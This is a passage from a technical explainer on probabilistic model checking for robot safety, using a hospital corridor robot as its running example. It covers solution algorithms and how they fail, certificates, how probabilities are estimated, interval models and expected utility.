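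**Policy iteration** starts with any policy, such as always passing, and solves that policy's equations exactly. It then checks each state for a better action. Passing gives a 0.02 probability of harm, while waiting now and passing afterwards gives 0.0085, so the method switches to waiting. Solving the equations for always waiting gives 0.00083, and the method stops because no other action improves on this.

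**Linear programming** replaces the minimum or maximum with a list of inequalities. For Pmin, the program finds the largest x with x ≤ 0.02 and x ≤ 0.0005 + 0.4x. The second inequality is stricter and gives 0.00083. For Pmax, the program finds the smallest x with x ≥ 0.02 and x ≥ 0.0005 + 0.4x. Large models have one variable for each state and one inequality for each available action.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that value iteration is the preferred method in most tools because it handles large models best. It is PRISM's default for MDPs, according to the current manual page *Solution methods and options*, and the alternatives work only with the engine that stores every state individually. The choice matters less for speed than people used to think. Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues compared the algorithms and found that value iteration, or its optimistic variant, is a sensible default,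 though other methods are better in specific settings.

### How value iteration can report too low a risk

Value iteration approaches the exact probability but never quite reaches it, so it needs a rule for when to stop. The usual rule is to stop when a round changes the values very little, but the changes can also be small when the values are converging slowly and are still far from the exact answer.

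Models with short steps often contain states that the system is very unlikely to leave at any given step. For example, an idle robot might stay in the same state with probability 0.999999 at each step and otherwise move to harm or safety with equal probability. If a step lasts a millisecond, the robot stands idle for about 17 minutes on average. It eventually leaves the state, so the probability of harm is exactly 0.5.

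After n rounds of value iteration, the number for this state is 0.5 × (1 − 0.999999ⁿ). Suppose the method stops when a round changes the number by less than one millionth of its value. Each round adds one millionth of the remaining distance to 0.5, so the method stops once that distance is smaller than the number itself. This happens after about 693,000 rounds, and the method reports 0.25.

A test of the absolute change is even worse. The first round raises the number from 0 to 0.0000005. That change is already less than one in a million, so the method stops and reports a risk of almost zero.

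By default, PRISM uses a relative test with a threshold of one in a million and a limit of 10,000 rounds. With these settings, it reaches the limit for the slow state before it can return a wrong answer, so it gives an error instead. The obvious response is to raise the limit, and with a limit of a million rounds the same calculation ends at 0.25.

Published examples are just as bad. *Interval Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* reports that, for an MDP with 41 states and a true probability of 0.5, PRISM returned about 0.1943 and another checker, MRMC, returned 0. *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) describes a model with only five states and a correct answer of 0.75. PRISM and Storm both returned 0.7248 with a threshold of one in a million. Tightening the threshold to one in a hundred million brought the result to 0.7497, still with no guarantee.

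These errors are always underestimates, because value iteration approaches the answer from below. If the robot must deliver the medicine with at least a certain probability, an underestimate only makes the check stricter. But underestimating the probability of harm is dangerous. With an upper bound of 0.3, the slow state passes the check at 0.25, although its real risk is 0.5.

Also querying the minimum probability of safety can expose the problem. If every run ends in either harm or safety, this probability and the maximum probability of harm add up to 1. For the slow state, value iteration gives 0.25 for each, so half the probability is missing. The figure for safety is also too low, so subtracting it from 1 gives an upper limit of 0.75 on the maximum probability of harm.

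Requirements with a time limit avoid the problem. Checking a formula such as `F<=1000 "harm"` takes exactly 1,000 rounds, so it doesn't rely on a stopping rule that could go wrong.

### Methods that bracket the answer

**Interval iteration** runs value iteration twice, once from 0 upwards and once from 1 downwards. The true probability lies between the two values, and the method stops when they are close enough. For the slow state, the gap after n rounds is 0.999999ⁿ, so reducing it to two in a million takes about 13 million rounds. An engineer who only needs to know whether the risk exceeds 0.01 could stop after about 20,000 rounds, when the lower value passes 0.01.

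The method usually reports the midpoint of the final interval. A cautious engineer should compare the upper end with the bound instead.

Interval iteration also has to merge end components first. Without merging, the upper bound for "blocked" in the corridor example would start at 1 and never fall, because the "hold" action always gives 1 again. Merging takes extra time and memory. In PRISM, the `-ii` switch turns on interval iteration.

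**Sound value iteration**, the method Quatmann and Katoen propose, keeps two numbers for each state: the probability x of having reached harm within k steps, and the probability y of still being undecided after k steps. In a Markov chain, the eventual probability of harm from any undecided state then lies between the smallest and the largest value of

x / (1 − y)

over all undecided states. This ratio is the share of harm among the runs that have already ended. For the slow state, one round gives x = 0.0000005 and y = 0.999999, so the ratio is 0.5. There is only one undecided state, which means that the smallest and largest ratios are equal and the method has the exact answer after a single round.

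It is rarely that fast in practice. Quatmann and Katoen measured an average speed-up of about 20% over interval iteration on 130 combinations of model and requirement. For MDPs, the method must also track whether a different action could still turn out to be best, and it needs the same merging of end components.

**Optimistic value iteration** relies on ordinary value iteration usually being right. Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019), in *Optimistic Value Iteration*, run the ordinary method until it stops, then raise all the numbers slightly as a guess at upper limits and apply the equations to them once more. If no number goes up, the raised numbers are proven upper limits. If the guess fails, the method returns to ordinary value iteration with a stricter stopping rule, then tries again.

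For the slow state, the first guess is just above 0.25. Another round raises it, so the method rejects it. About 20 guesses fail before one succeeds. On ordinary models the first or second guess usually works, and in most of Hartmanns and Kaminski's tests the proof added less than 50% to the running time. In theory the method may never stop, but it stopped on every benchmark they tried.

The following figures, calculated for the slow state with a precision of about one in a million, show how much the methods can differ on a hard case:

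| Method | Rounds | Reported probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration, absolute test | 1 | 0.0000005 |
| Value iteration, relative test | 693,000 | 0.25 |
| Interval iteration | 13 million | 0.5 |
| Sound value iteration | 1 | 0.5 |
| Optimistic value iteration | 14 million | 0.5 |

Exact arithmetic is another option, and the simplest one for small models like the corridor. It also gives the correct result when the probability equals the bound. The corridor meets the requirement `P<=0.02 [ F "collision" ]` exactly at the bound, so a tiny rounding error could turn "true" into "false". But in large models, the fractions can become very long and slow the calculation down.

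### Certificates

*A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) lists several bugs in sound methods. The published pseudocode of sound value iteration has a small omission that causes trouble on one of 78 standard models. The model checker mcsta had a version of interval iteration, for expected costs and rewards, that never settles on an answer for some inputs. Computers also round many of the numbers they store, which can push a supposed upper limit below the true value.

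A certificate lets someone confirm a result without trusting the program that produced it. A certificate that Pmax is at most 0.02 in the corridor lists a number for each state: 0.02 for "blocked", 0.001 for "clear", 1 for "collision" and 0 for the other two. To check it, one puts these numbers into the equations once, which takes only a pocket calculator. In "blocked", passing gives 0.02 and waiting gives 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.0085. In "clear", going gives 0.001. The end states keep their numbers. No result is higher than the number listed for its state, which proves that the true probabilities are no higher either.

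Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, extended Storm to produce such lists. They also wrote a separate checking program and proved it correct with a proof assistant, software that verifies each step of a mathematical proof. They solved and certified 396 of 447 test cases. Producing a certificate took up to about four times as long as the ordinary calculation. It usually took less than a minute for models with up to 100,000 states, and usually exceeded the 15-minute limit for models with more than 10 million.

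Certifying that a risk is at least some value is harder. With the "hold" action, the number 1 for "blocked" satisfies the equations, so a certificate that lists only probabilities could wrongly show that a collision is certain. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore require a second list, which gives the number of steps needed to reach harm by actions that maintain the claimed probability. "Hold" never reaches harm, so the false claim fails. The second list is needed only to prove that a robot fails its check. Passing means that the risk is at most the bound, which the simpler certificate can show.

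Because of rounding errors, ordinary interval iteration produced many invalid certificates, so the team had to round down when computing lower bounds and up when computing upper bounds. The certificates also helped the team find bugs in its own additions to Storm.

Kohlen and colleagues instead verified the algorithm itself. They proved interval iteration correct from the mathematics down to the low-level code that does the rounding, then built this code into mcsta. On 49 test cases, mostly with millions of states, it was as fast as the unverified versions but used about 20% more memory than mcsta's standard version.

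Neither project verifies the software that reads the model file and builds the MDP from it, so a bug there could still lead to a certified answer about the wrong model. A certificate also cannot detect an engineer's mistake in the file, such as a wrong probability. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) provides certificates for checking several requirements together in MDPs.

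### When the model becomes too large

Every variable the engineer adds can multiply the number of states. Ten yes-or-no variables give up to 1,024 states, and 30 give more than a billion. According to Storm's developers, most techniques need the whole model in memory.

In *Strategy Synthesis for Autonomous Agents using PRISM*, Giaquinta, Hoffmann and colleagues report model sizes for a drone that searches a grid for objects and returns to base to recharge. The model has to record the drone's position, its battery level and which cells it has already searched.

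| Model | States | Time to solve |
|---|---|---|
| 4×4 grid, one object | 403,298 | 1.2 seconds |
| 5×4 grid, one object | 5.3 million | 15 seconds |
| 6×4 grid, one object | 64.5 million | 3.3 minutes |
| 6×4 grid, two objects | 149.7 million | 8.6 minutes |
| 5×4 grid, two drones that can idle and switch sensors | 691 million | 4.1 hours |

Each extra column of four cells multiplies the number of states by 12 or 13. A seemingly small modelling choice can increase it even more. When the team let the single drone switch its search sensors to low power, so that it could cross a cell without searching it, the 4×4 model grew from 403,298 states to 27.6 million.

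For the largest model, storing one ordinary number per state takes about 5.5 gigabytes, not counting the transitions. Interval iteration and sound value iteration store two numbers per state.

To keep the models small, Giaquinta and colleagues treated the flight back to base as a single step and removed every move after which the drone could not get home on its remaining battery. For one grid, this cut the number of states from 24.3 million to 11.8 million. Removing those moves is reasonable when the aim is to find the fastest search. In a check for harm, it would be a serious mistake unless the real drone is also prevented from making them, because the check should find cases where a drone runs out of power and falls on someone.

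They could also split a model into pieces. For a drone with a fixed search path, they built a separate model for each of the 378 possible positions of two objects, with about 200,000 states each, and averaged the results. This works only if the policy is fixed. If PRISM optimized the policy separately for each piece, the drone would fly straight to the objects, using location information that would not be available in a real search.

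A model's size can also limit how it represents other people and the surroundings. Giaquinta and colleagues wanted to separate the drone's choices from uncertainty about how long its actions take, which requires a stochastic game. PRISM-games could not handle models of this size at the time, so the researchers left that uncertainty out.

### Simulation instead of equations

Statistical model checking replaces the equations with simulation. The program generates many random runs of the model and counts how many end in harm. It stores only the current state of each run, so it can handle huge models, and the number of runs needed does not depend on the number of states.

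Budde et al. (2025) define a statistical model checker as sound if it returns an interval of a chosen width that contains the true probability with a chosen confidence. At 95% confidence, up to one interval in 20 may miss the true value, so an engineer who checks 20 requirements this way should expect that one of the results could be wrong.

Rare harms are difficult because most runs contain no information about them. In 1,000 simulated deliveries, the robot that always waits has a 43% chance of hitting nobody at all, and the simulation would then suggest that its risk is zero. Estimating a small probability p to within 10% of its value, at 95% confidence, takes about 384/p runs:

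| Probability of harm | Runs needed | Time at 10,000 runs per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 19,000 | 2 seconds |
| 0.00083 | 460,000 | 46 seconds |
| 1 in a million | 384 million | 11 hours |
| 1 in 100 million | 38 billion | 44 days |

Showing only that the risk is below a bound takes fewer runs. If n runs contain no harm, the probability of harm is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so three million harmless runs support a bound of one in a million. But if the true risk is close to the bound, some of those runs will probably end in harm, and the engineer will need many more runs. Some techniques make harmful events more frequent in the simulation and correct for this afterwards, but the engineer has to know in advance which events lead to harm.

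Open choices are a deeper problem, because a simulator has to do something whenever the model leaves an action open. If it tosses a fair coin between passing and waiting in the corridor, the collision probability x satisfies

x = 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × (0.0005 + 0.4x)

which gives about 0.0128. This is neither Pmax (0.02) nor Pmin (0.00083), and says little about a robot that does not toss coins. In larger models, random choices can miss the worst case entirely. If harm requires one particular sequence of 20 two-way choices, coin tosses produce it about once in a million runs, even though a badly written controller might produce it every time.

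A program can also search for bad policies and simulate each one. Finding one that often causes harm is good evidence that Pmax is high. Failing to find one does not show that Pmax is low, because the search may have missed it. Simulation therefore suits a finished robot whose policy is fixed and whose surroundings have known probabilities. Proving that no policy exceeds the bound still requires solving the equations, either for the full model or for a smaller one that a computer can handle.

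## Where the probabilities come from

The calculations so far took the probabilities in the model as given. In the corridor example, a robot that waits once and then passes has a collision probability of 0.0085, which meets the bound of 0.01. This result depends on the model's figure of 0.02 for "pass". If the true figure is 0.03, the collision probability rises to 0.0125 and exceeds the bound. Engineers get such figures from expert judgement, simulations, recordings of people and sensor tests.

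### Expert judgement: a farm robot with a harmful lamp

Adam and colleagues modelled a robot that treats strawberry plants with ultraviolet light at night to control mildew without fungicides. The light harms human eyes. An earlier hazard analysis had found that the riskiest moment is when somebody approaches from the side while the robot is moving from one row to the next.

The model has three zones around the robot: green (more than 7 m away), yellow (3 to 7 m) and red (less than 3 m). An injury means that a person is in the red zone while the robot is changing rows. If the robot detects the person in the green or yellow zone, it pauses. The chance that someone comes closer depends on how aware they are of the danger:

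| Person | Enters green | Enters yellow | Enters red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determined to reach the robot | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unaware of the risk, but cautious close up | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Aware | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The team compared three detectors. The best one detects a person with probability 0.99 in either zone. The average one has an accuracy of 0.7 in the yellow zone and 0.4 in the green zone, and the third does not work. PRISM computed an injury probability above 0.1 without a working detector and above 0.01 with the average one. The average detector cut the risk by a factor of about 10, and the best one by about 100. Awareness also lowered the risk, but not to an acceptable level.

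The study assumes all these probabilities and reports no measurements to support them. Halving the chance that a person approaches would roughly halve the risk with every detector, so that assumption has little effect on how the detectors compare. The best detector's assumed accuracy of 0.99 has a large effect, because at 0.95 it would miss a person five times as often.

The study can't show whether warnings work, because Adam and colleagues included the effect of the robot's lights and sounds in the approach probabilities. A better warning system reduces injuries in this model only if the modeller assumes that it keeps people away.

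The size of the red zone is another assumption. Guevara, Khalid and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic model-checking of collaborative robots*, studied the same use of ultraviolet light and put the safe distance at 7 m. If 7 m is right, a detection in the yellow zone comes too late. Only detections in the green zone then count, and the average detector misses more people there than it detects.

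The probabilities also depend on the formula, which measures the chance that the person is in the red zone while the robot is changing rows at a given time t, not the chance that this has happened by time t. Without a detector, a determined person always reaches the red zone and nearly always stays there. The robot changes rows roughly a tenth of the time, so the probability at any one moment is around 0.1, but the probability of at least one injury approaches 1 as the person stays longer.

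Adam and colleagues present their method mainly as an aid to early design, and it suits that purpose. Their figures do not predict how often the robot will injure someone. PRISM also could not compute a worst case over open choices, because the model is a Markov chain and has none.

Experts can give their estimates in a more structured way. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a study of a pharmacy's procedures in which experts rated working conditions and mental demands, and a standard method converted the ratings into rates of human error. The rates still depend on the experts' judgement, but this method makes that judgement easier to inspect.

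### Simulation

A simulator can supply numbers for actions that are too expensive or dangerous to try. Hoffmann, Ireland and colleagues did this in *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM* (2016) for a drone that searches an arena for objects and carries them to a deposit site. They simulated individual actions in detail, such as positioning the drone above an object, and used the resulting times and probabilities in a PRISM model of the whole mission.

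PRISM needed whole numbers for the times, so the team entered both the rounded-down and rounded-up values and left the choice between them open. With three objects and a limit of 900 seconds, the drone completes its mission with a probability between 0.6787 and 0.7610 and makes an emergency landing with a probability between 0.0552 and 0.0628.

This division of labour saves a lot of time. PRISM took between 5 and 14 minutes to check each property on a model with 116 million states, whereas simulating 10,000 complete missions takes over two weeks.

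The two ends of each range differ only because of the rounding. If the simulator makes flying too easy, both ends are too optimistic, and the width of the range doesn't reflect that error. Hoffmann and colleagues leave a proof of the link between simulation and model to future work. Even with that proof, somebody would still have to compare the simulator with a real drone.

### Recordings of people

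In the corridor, the probabilities for the person are the hardest to obtain. *Model Checking For Safe Navigation Among Humans* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2018) took them from experiments in which people walked along a virtual pavement and had to follow the path, avoid obstacles and collect litter.

Earlier researchers had used a learning algorithm to infer from such walks how attractive each move was to the walker. The result is a score q for turning left, going straight on or turning right, which depends on the distance and angle to the nearest waypoint, obstacle and piece of litter. Junges and colleagues convert the scores into probabilities:

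P(move i) = e^(qᵢ/τ) / Σ e^(qⱼ/τ)

The temperature τ controls how variable the person's choices are. If the scores are 1 for straight on, 0.9 for left and 0.5 for right, the person turns right with probability 0.005 when τ = 0.1 and 0.24 when τ = 1. If the robot is on the person's right, its estimated risk depends heavily on τ.

Junges and colleagues leave the person's move nondeterministic when the data do not determine a score, for instance because nobody encountered the situation or because two obstacles are equally close. Adding a robot produces a stochastic game in which the robot has to cope with whatever the person does in those situations.

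They first checked the model of the person on its own, which was a good test of the data. On a 20×20 grid, a walker who only had to follow the path usually needed more than 30 steps to reach the other side. The modelled people walk in wavy lines because the scores reward reaching a waypoint but do not penalise detours. They also leave the grid with substantial probability. The gap between the minimum and maximum probabilities was often large, so the missing data affected the results.

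The team then computed policies for a robot crossing an 8×8 grid, using a simple rule to fill the gaps in the data. One policy has a 0.92 probability of reaching the other side without a crash within 10 steps, and 0.93 within 30. A slower policy has probabilities of 0.90 and 0.99. Leaving the gaps open took much more computing time. On an 11×11 grid, finding a good policy for the game took 70 hours.

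The people in this model have no memory, and a single temperature describes all their variability. They also either ignore the robot or treat it as a stationary obstacle. Junges and colleagues think the model quite likely contains behaviour that contradicts what researchers observed in the experiments.

### Tests of a camera

Many robots use a neural network to recognise people, and engineers can measure how often the network is wrong. In *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (2024), Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues put the network's uncertainty into the model before computing a policy, so that the policy allows for misperception. According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, the method's applications include mobile robots and a system that monitors whether drivers of partly automated cars are paying attention.

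Modelers usually start with a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the network gave each output in each true state. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) explains how to turn these counts into transition probabilities. If the network reports an empty corridor for 10 out of 1,000 test images that show a person, the estimated probability of a miss is 0.01. Each true state needs its own representative images. An average over bright and dark corridors would describe neither accurately, so *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds a separate model for each environmental condition.

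Treating the measured frequency as the true probability can give badly wrong results. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simulated car that should brake for a stationary vehicle. They drove towards the vehicle 500 times at constant speed, recorded the distances at which the network detected it, and built their models from the resulting 181,000 data points. They then let the car brake for itself in another 500 runs, and it crashed in 330 of them.

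The true probability of a crash is therefore about 0.66, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.62 to 0.70. The models built from plain frequencies never gave a range that included the true probability of stopping safely.

Cleaveland and colleagues replaced each frequency with a range:

1. They divided the distances into bins.
2. For each bin, they computed a Clopper-Pearson interval, a confidence interval for a probability that never captures the true value less often than it promises.
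3. They widened each interval, because the network's accuracy changes with distance even inside a bin. A curve fitted to all the data gave the amount.

The resulting ranges contained the true safety probability for every bin width tested. Without the third step, the ranges contained it only when the bins were small. But a small bin contains fewer data points, so its interval is wider.

The guarantee assumes that the fitted curve captures how much the accuracy changes within a bin. The intervals also treat the images as independent, although each run produced about 360 of them and successive images look much alike. The obstacle was a red Toyota Prius in every run, so the data don't measure how well the network would detect a cyclist.

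### How many trials a rare harm needs

If the probability of harm is p, then n independent trials all end without harm with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the true probability is below p, this number must be at most 0.05. For p = 0.01, the smallest n that achieves this is 299. The previous section applied the same arithmetic to simulated runs, which cost almost nothing. Real deliveries take time:

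| Bound on the probability of harm | Harm-free trials needed | Time for one robot making 20 deliveries a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 15 days |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 5 months |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 4 years |
| One in a million | about 3 million | 410 years |

The test also usually fails robots that only just meet the bound. The robot that waits once and then passes has a collision probability of 0.0085, but it would complete 299 deliveries without a collision only 8% of the time, compared with 78% for the robot that always waits.

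An engineer who makes a minor fix and restarts the count after every collision will eventually record 299 collision-free deliveries in a row, even with a dangerous robot. To allow for one collision, the engineer has to plan for it in advance, and then needs 473 deliveries with at most one collision.

A model with many estimated probabilities needs more data for each one, because every additional confidence interval could be wrong. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) describes the standard remedy of dividing the permitted error among all the transitions. With 100 unknown probabilities and an overall confidence of 95%, each interval may be wrong only 0.05% of the time. Showing that one of these probabilities is below 0.01 then takes 757 harm-free trials, instead of the 299 needed at 95% confidence.

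Modelling still reduces the number of trials needed if harm requires several events that are each fairly common. An engineer can measure how often people block the corridor, how often they move and how often the robot touches someone while passing, then use the model checker to combine the results. This saves trials only if the model combines them correctly.

The trials can hurt people. Estimating the collision probability of "pass" takes hundreds of attempts to squeeze past somebody. These would have to be done at low speed with informed volunteers or dummies, neither of which will behave quite like a visitor looking for the right ward.

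### Adding prior knowledge

Nobody can run 3 million deliveries before a robot's first day at work, but engineers usually know something about it already. Bayesian estimation combines this knowledge, the prior, with the observations. Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, use the following formula for events that happen regularly:

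estimated rate = (t₀λ₀ + n) / (t₀ + t)

Here λ₀ is the rate the experts expect, and n is the number of events observed in time t. The experts' opinion counts as much as an observation period of length t₀. Suppose they expect one collision per 1,000 hours, and the robot then runs for 1,500 hours without one. If t₀ is 500 hours, the estimate is 0.00025 collisions per hour. If t₀ is 5,000 hours, the estimate is 0.00077. Zhao and colleagues therefore let the engineer enter ranges for λ₀ and t₀, which produce a range for the answer.

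The probability of a catastrophe is harder to estimate because there may be no observations of one. Zhao and colleagues point out that the estimate is then highly sensitive to the prior, and that engineers can seldom justify a complete prior distribution. Their method requires only a partial statement of belief, such as "we are 90% sure that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 hours", and finds the highest and lowest estimates that any prior consistent with that statement could produce.

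Suppose the robot has run for 1,000 hours without an accident. The highest possible estimate is then about 1.4 accidents per 10,000 hours if the engineers are 90% sure of their statement, and about 3.8 if they are only 50% sure. Without any prior, the 1,000 hours would support only a 95% upper limit of about 30 per 10,000 hours. Most of the reassurance therefore comes from the engineers' statement, which they have to defend.

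Zhao and colleagues suggest two ways to obtain such statements. In the Delphi method, experts answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. Reference class forecasting starts from the record of similar past projects. But experts who all trained on the same kind of robot may share a mistake, and a good record in warehouses is weak evidence about a hospital ward, where people are frailer and less used to robots. A prior from the manufacturer needs particular scrutiny because the manufacturer wants the robot to pass. A useful test is to repeat the calculation with a well-informed sceptic's prior and see whether the robot still meets its bound.

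Zhao and colleagues give the example of an underwater robot that cleans the chains of floating wind turbines, with a 5% limit on the probability of catastrophic damage. The prior gave a probability of about 88% that the rate of such damage was below one or two in a hundred million. They drew the exact values partly at random and ran the mission in a simulator. The example shows that the method runs, but a real operator would need evidence for the 88%. The robot also updated its estimates during the mission, a practice that belongs with monitoring after deployment.

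### Interval models and the worst case

An interval model gives each transition probability as a range, and the model checker looks for the worst combination of values in those ranges. Suppose one wait in the corridor leads to "clear" with probability 0.4 to 0.6, "still blocked" with 0.3 to 0.5 and "too late" with 0.05 to 0.15. The probabilities must add up to 1, so they can't all take their worst values.

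To find the highest risk of lateness for a robot that always waits, the program first sets each probability to the lower end of its range. These add up to 0.75, and the program gives the remaining 0.25 to the worst outcomes first. "Too late" rises to its limit of 0.15, and the rest raises "still blocked" to 0.45. The probability that the robot is late is then 0.15/(1 − 0.45), or about 0.27, compared with 0.17 in the original model. The most favourable values give 0.08.

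In larger models, the program repeats this step for every state and action in each round of value iteration. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) calls the method robust value iteration and notes that both PRISM and Storm include it. To find a policy, the program should look for the one that performs best under the worst probabilities. Using the best probabilities instead would assume that the robot has good luck.

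The ranges can also be too wide to settle the question. For a robot that waits once and then passes, the collision probability is 0.0005 + 0.4q, where q is the collision probability of passing. The robot meets the bound of 0.01 as long as q is at most 0.02375. Suppose 10 of 500 passes in a trial ended in a collision. The estimate of q is 0.02, which is low enough, but the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from about 0.0096 to 0.0365. The robot's collision probability could therefore be anywhere from 0.0043 to 0.0151, and the check is inconclusive because that range includes 0.01. If the observed rate stayed at 0.02, it would take more than 6,000 passes to bring the upper end of the interval for q below 0.02375.

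Before collecting that much data, it makes sense to find out which numbers matter. This is called sensitivity analysis. For the same robot, one can change each probability in turn and see when the verdict changes:

| Probability | Value in the model | Robot fails above | Room for error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision when passing | 0.02 | 0.02375 | 19% |
| Still blocked after one wait ("too late" stays at 0.1) | 0.4 | 0.479 | 20% |
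| Collision when the corridor is clear | 0.001 | 0.004 | 300% |

Here the engineer should measure how often people stay put instead of wasting time on more trials in a clear corridor. That frequency matters as much as the collision probability of passing, and it can be observed without hitting anyone. Parametric model checking, which Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention as a tool for this kind of analysis, treats such probabilities as unknowns and can show their effect in models too large to work out by hand.

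Changing one number at a time can make the robot look safer than it is. For example, a 0.022 probability of collision when passing and a 0.45 probability that the corridor stays blocked are each within their own limits, but together they give a collision probability of 0.0104 and the robot fails. An interval model detects this failure because it varies all the numbers together.

Ranges that include zero are common, because a Clopper-Pearson interval starts at zero whenever the event never occurred in the data. They need special care because a transition with probability zero does not exist, so the model may have a different structure at that end of the range. If "clear" and "too late" could both have probability zero, a robot that always waits might stand in the corridor for ever, neither late nor finished. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* notes that robust value iteration can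 handle this for simple questions, such as the probability of reaching a harm state. For more complex requirements, one can replace the zero with a very small number if the transition is known to be possible. Otherwise, as *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows, the check becomes more like a game against an opponent and needs different algorithms.

### What no interval covers

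An interval accounts for the uncertainty that comes from having too little data about a number in the model. It does not account for the model having the wrong states, people changing, or a common cause behind events assumed to be independent. More data can make the problem worse, because the intervals shrink around the wrong answer.

**Missing states.** In the corridor where half the people wear headphones, an engineer who recorded a million first waits would estimate the probability of "still blocked" at about 0.4, with a very narrow interval. At the second wait, only people with headphones are left, and the true probability is 0.8. The engineer could have noticed this by recording first and second waits separately, which is an easy test for any model that sends the robot back to the same state.

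**People who adapt.** Suppose staff get used to the robot giving way, and the chance that they step aside during a wait falls from 0.5 to 0.3. If the chance of being too late stays at 0.1, the corridor remains blocked with probability 0.6. The collision probability of waiting once and then passing rises from 0.0085 to 0.0123, so the robot exceeds its bound even though its software has not changed.

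People can also adapt in ways that make a robot safer. Guevara and colleagues found that a farm robot that detects people reliably can still harm them in some situations if they have not been well trained in how to behave around it. A probability measured among trained farm workers is therefore no guide to the risk for untrained visitors. The modeller could give the two groups separate initial states, as with people with and without headphones.

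**Dependence between events.** Suppose a camera misses a person in 1% of images, and the robot takes three images before it would hit someone. If the misses are independent, all three fail with probability one in a million. Now suppose one person in 1,000 wears a dark coat that the network never recognises. The overall miss rate can still be 1%, and a test on separate images would confirm it. But the camera misses that person in all three images, so the probability of three misses is at least one in 1,000. A model that assumes independence therefore underestimates the danger by a factor of at least a thousand, even though its 1% miss rate is correct.

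The best protection is to compare the model's predictions with complete encounters, as Cleaveland and colleagues did when they let the car brake for itself. Harm is usually too rare for this comparison, but near misses, long waits and sudden stops happen more often, and a model that predicts them badly is unlikely to be right about collisions.

### A guess, the worst case or a word

Sometimes there are no data and no expert with a defensible opinion. The modeller can still guess, allow for the worst, or give up on numbers and describe the risk in words. Each choice leads to a different result for the robot that waits once and then passes:

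| What the modeller enters for "collision when passing" | Collision probability | Verdict for a bound of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| A guess of 0.02 | 0.0085 | Pass |
| The interval from 500 trials | 0.0043 to 0.0151 | Undecided |
| Any value from 0 to 1 (worst case) | up to 0.4005 | Fail |
| "Low" | none | No verdict |

*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) describes a care robot that brings medicine to a patient who refuses it. The robot must decide whether to accept the refusal, try again later or try again at once. It rates the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition from 0 to 10. Fuzzy logic then converts each rating into degrees of membership in verbal categories, so an illness can be "high" in severity to degree 0.9 and "medium" to a lesser degree.

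Experts write rules such as "if severity is high and mental condition is bad, the risk is high", and attach a certainty factor to each, which is 0.9 for this rule. If severity is high to degree 0.9 and mental condition is bad to degree 0.8, the program takes the smaller degree, 0.8, and multiplies it by the certainty factor, which gives 0.72 for "the risk is high". When the risk is high, the robot tries again at once.

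Dyoub and Lisi check the rules for gaps, contradictions, loops and duplicates, then compare them with a reference model built with experts. The comparison showed that the rules left out the long-term consequences of missing the medicine, and that a whole rule was missing. After they added both, one of two test cases still failed, because the program supported "try again later" only to degree 0.64 and the experts had required more than 0.7.

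Nurses and doctors can read such rules and object to them, which is hard to do with a table of transition probabilities. But the 0.72 is not a probability and does not mean that 72 out of 100 such patients come to harm, so nobody can compare it with a bound of 0.01, add it up over a year or refute it by counting injuries. The reference model also comes from experts, so agreement with it shows only that the program reflects their opinion.

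Graded words are therefore best for deciding which hazards deserve proper study, or for decisions where no limit on the probability of harm applies. Worst-case nondeterminism suits unpredictable behaviour with known limits, such as how fast a person can walk. A guess is acceptable for comparing designs, as in the farm robot study, but is a weak basis for approving a robot.

If a guess is unavoidable, the engineer can at least check the probability against a threshold instead of estimating its exact value. Few people could say whether the probability of hitting someone while passing is 0.02 or 0.03, but the result depends only on whether it is below 0.02375, or about 1 in 42. A porter who has squeezed past people in that corridor for years may have a view on that, and 125 passes in a row without a collision would show with 95% confidence that the probability is below the threshold.

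## Weighing different harms: where the utilities come from

A bound on the probability of harm cannot settle every choice. If the corridor robot's harm states include both collisions and late medicine, its lowest achievable probability of harm is 0.02. Every policy then fails a bound of 0.01, but the robot still has to do something. Switching it off doesn't help, because then the medicine never arrives. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of 48 ethical machines, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) point out that deciding not to act is also a moral choice.

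A bound also counts all harm states equally, so a policy gets the same result whether a collision causes a bruise or a broken hip. The engineer can set a separate bound for each harm, but sometimes no policy meets them all. Sometimes several policies do, and the bounds don't show which is best. Choosing a policy then requires judging how bad each harm is compared with the others.

### Expected utility

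The standard method gives every outcome a utility and selects the policy with the highest average:

EU(π) = Σ P(o | π) · U(o)

The sum is over outcomes o, and P(o | π) is the probability of o under policy π. In the corridor example, we can score an on-time delivery 0, a late one −1 and a collision −c, so one collision is as bad as c late deliveries.

| Policy | Expected utility | If c = 5 | If c = 20 |
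|---|---|---|---|
| Always pass | −0.02c | −0.10 | −0.40 |
| Wait once, then pass | −0.1 − 0.0085c | −0.14 | −0.27 |
| Always wait | −0.167 − 0.00083c | −0.17 | −0.18 |

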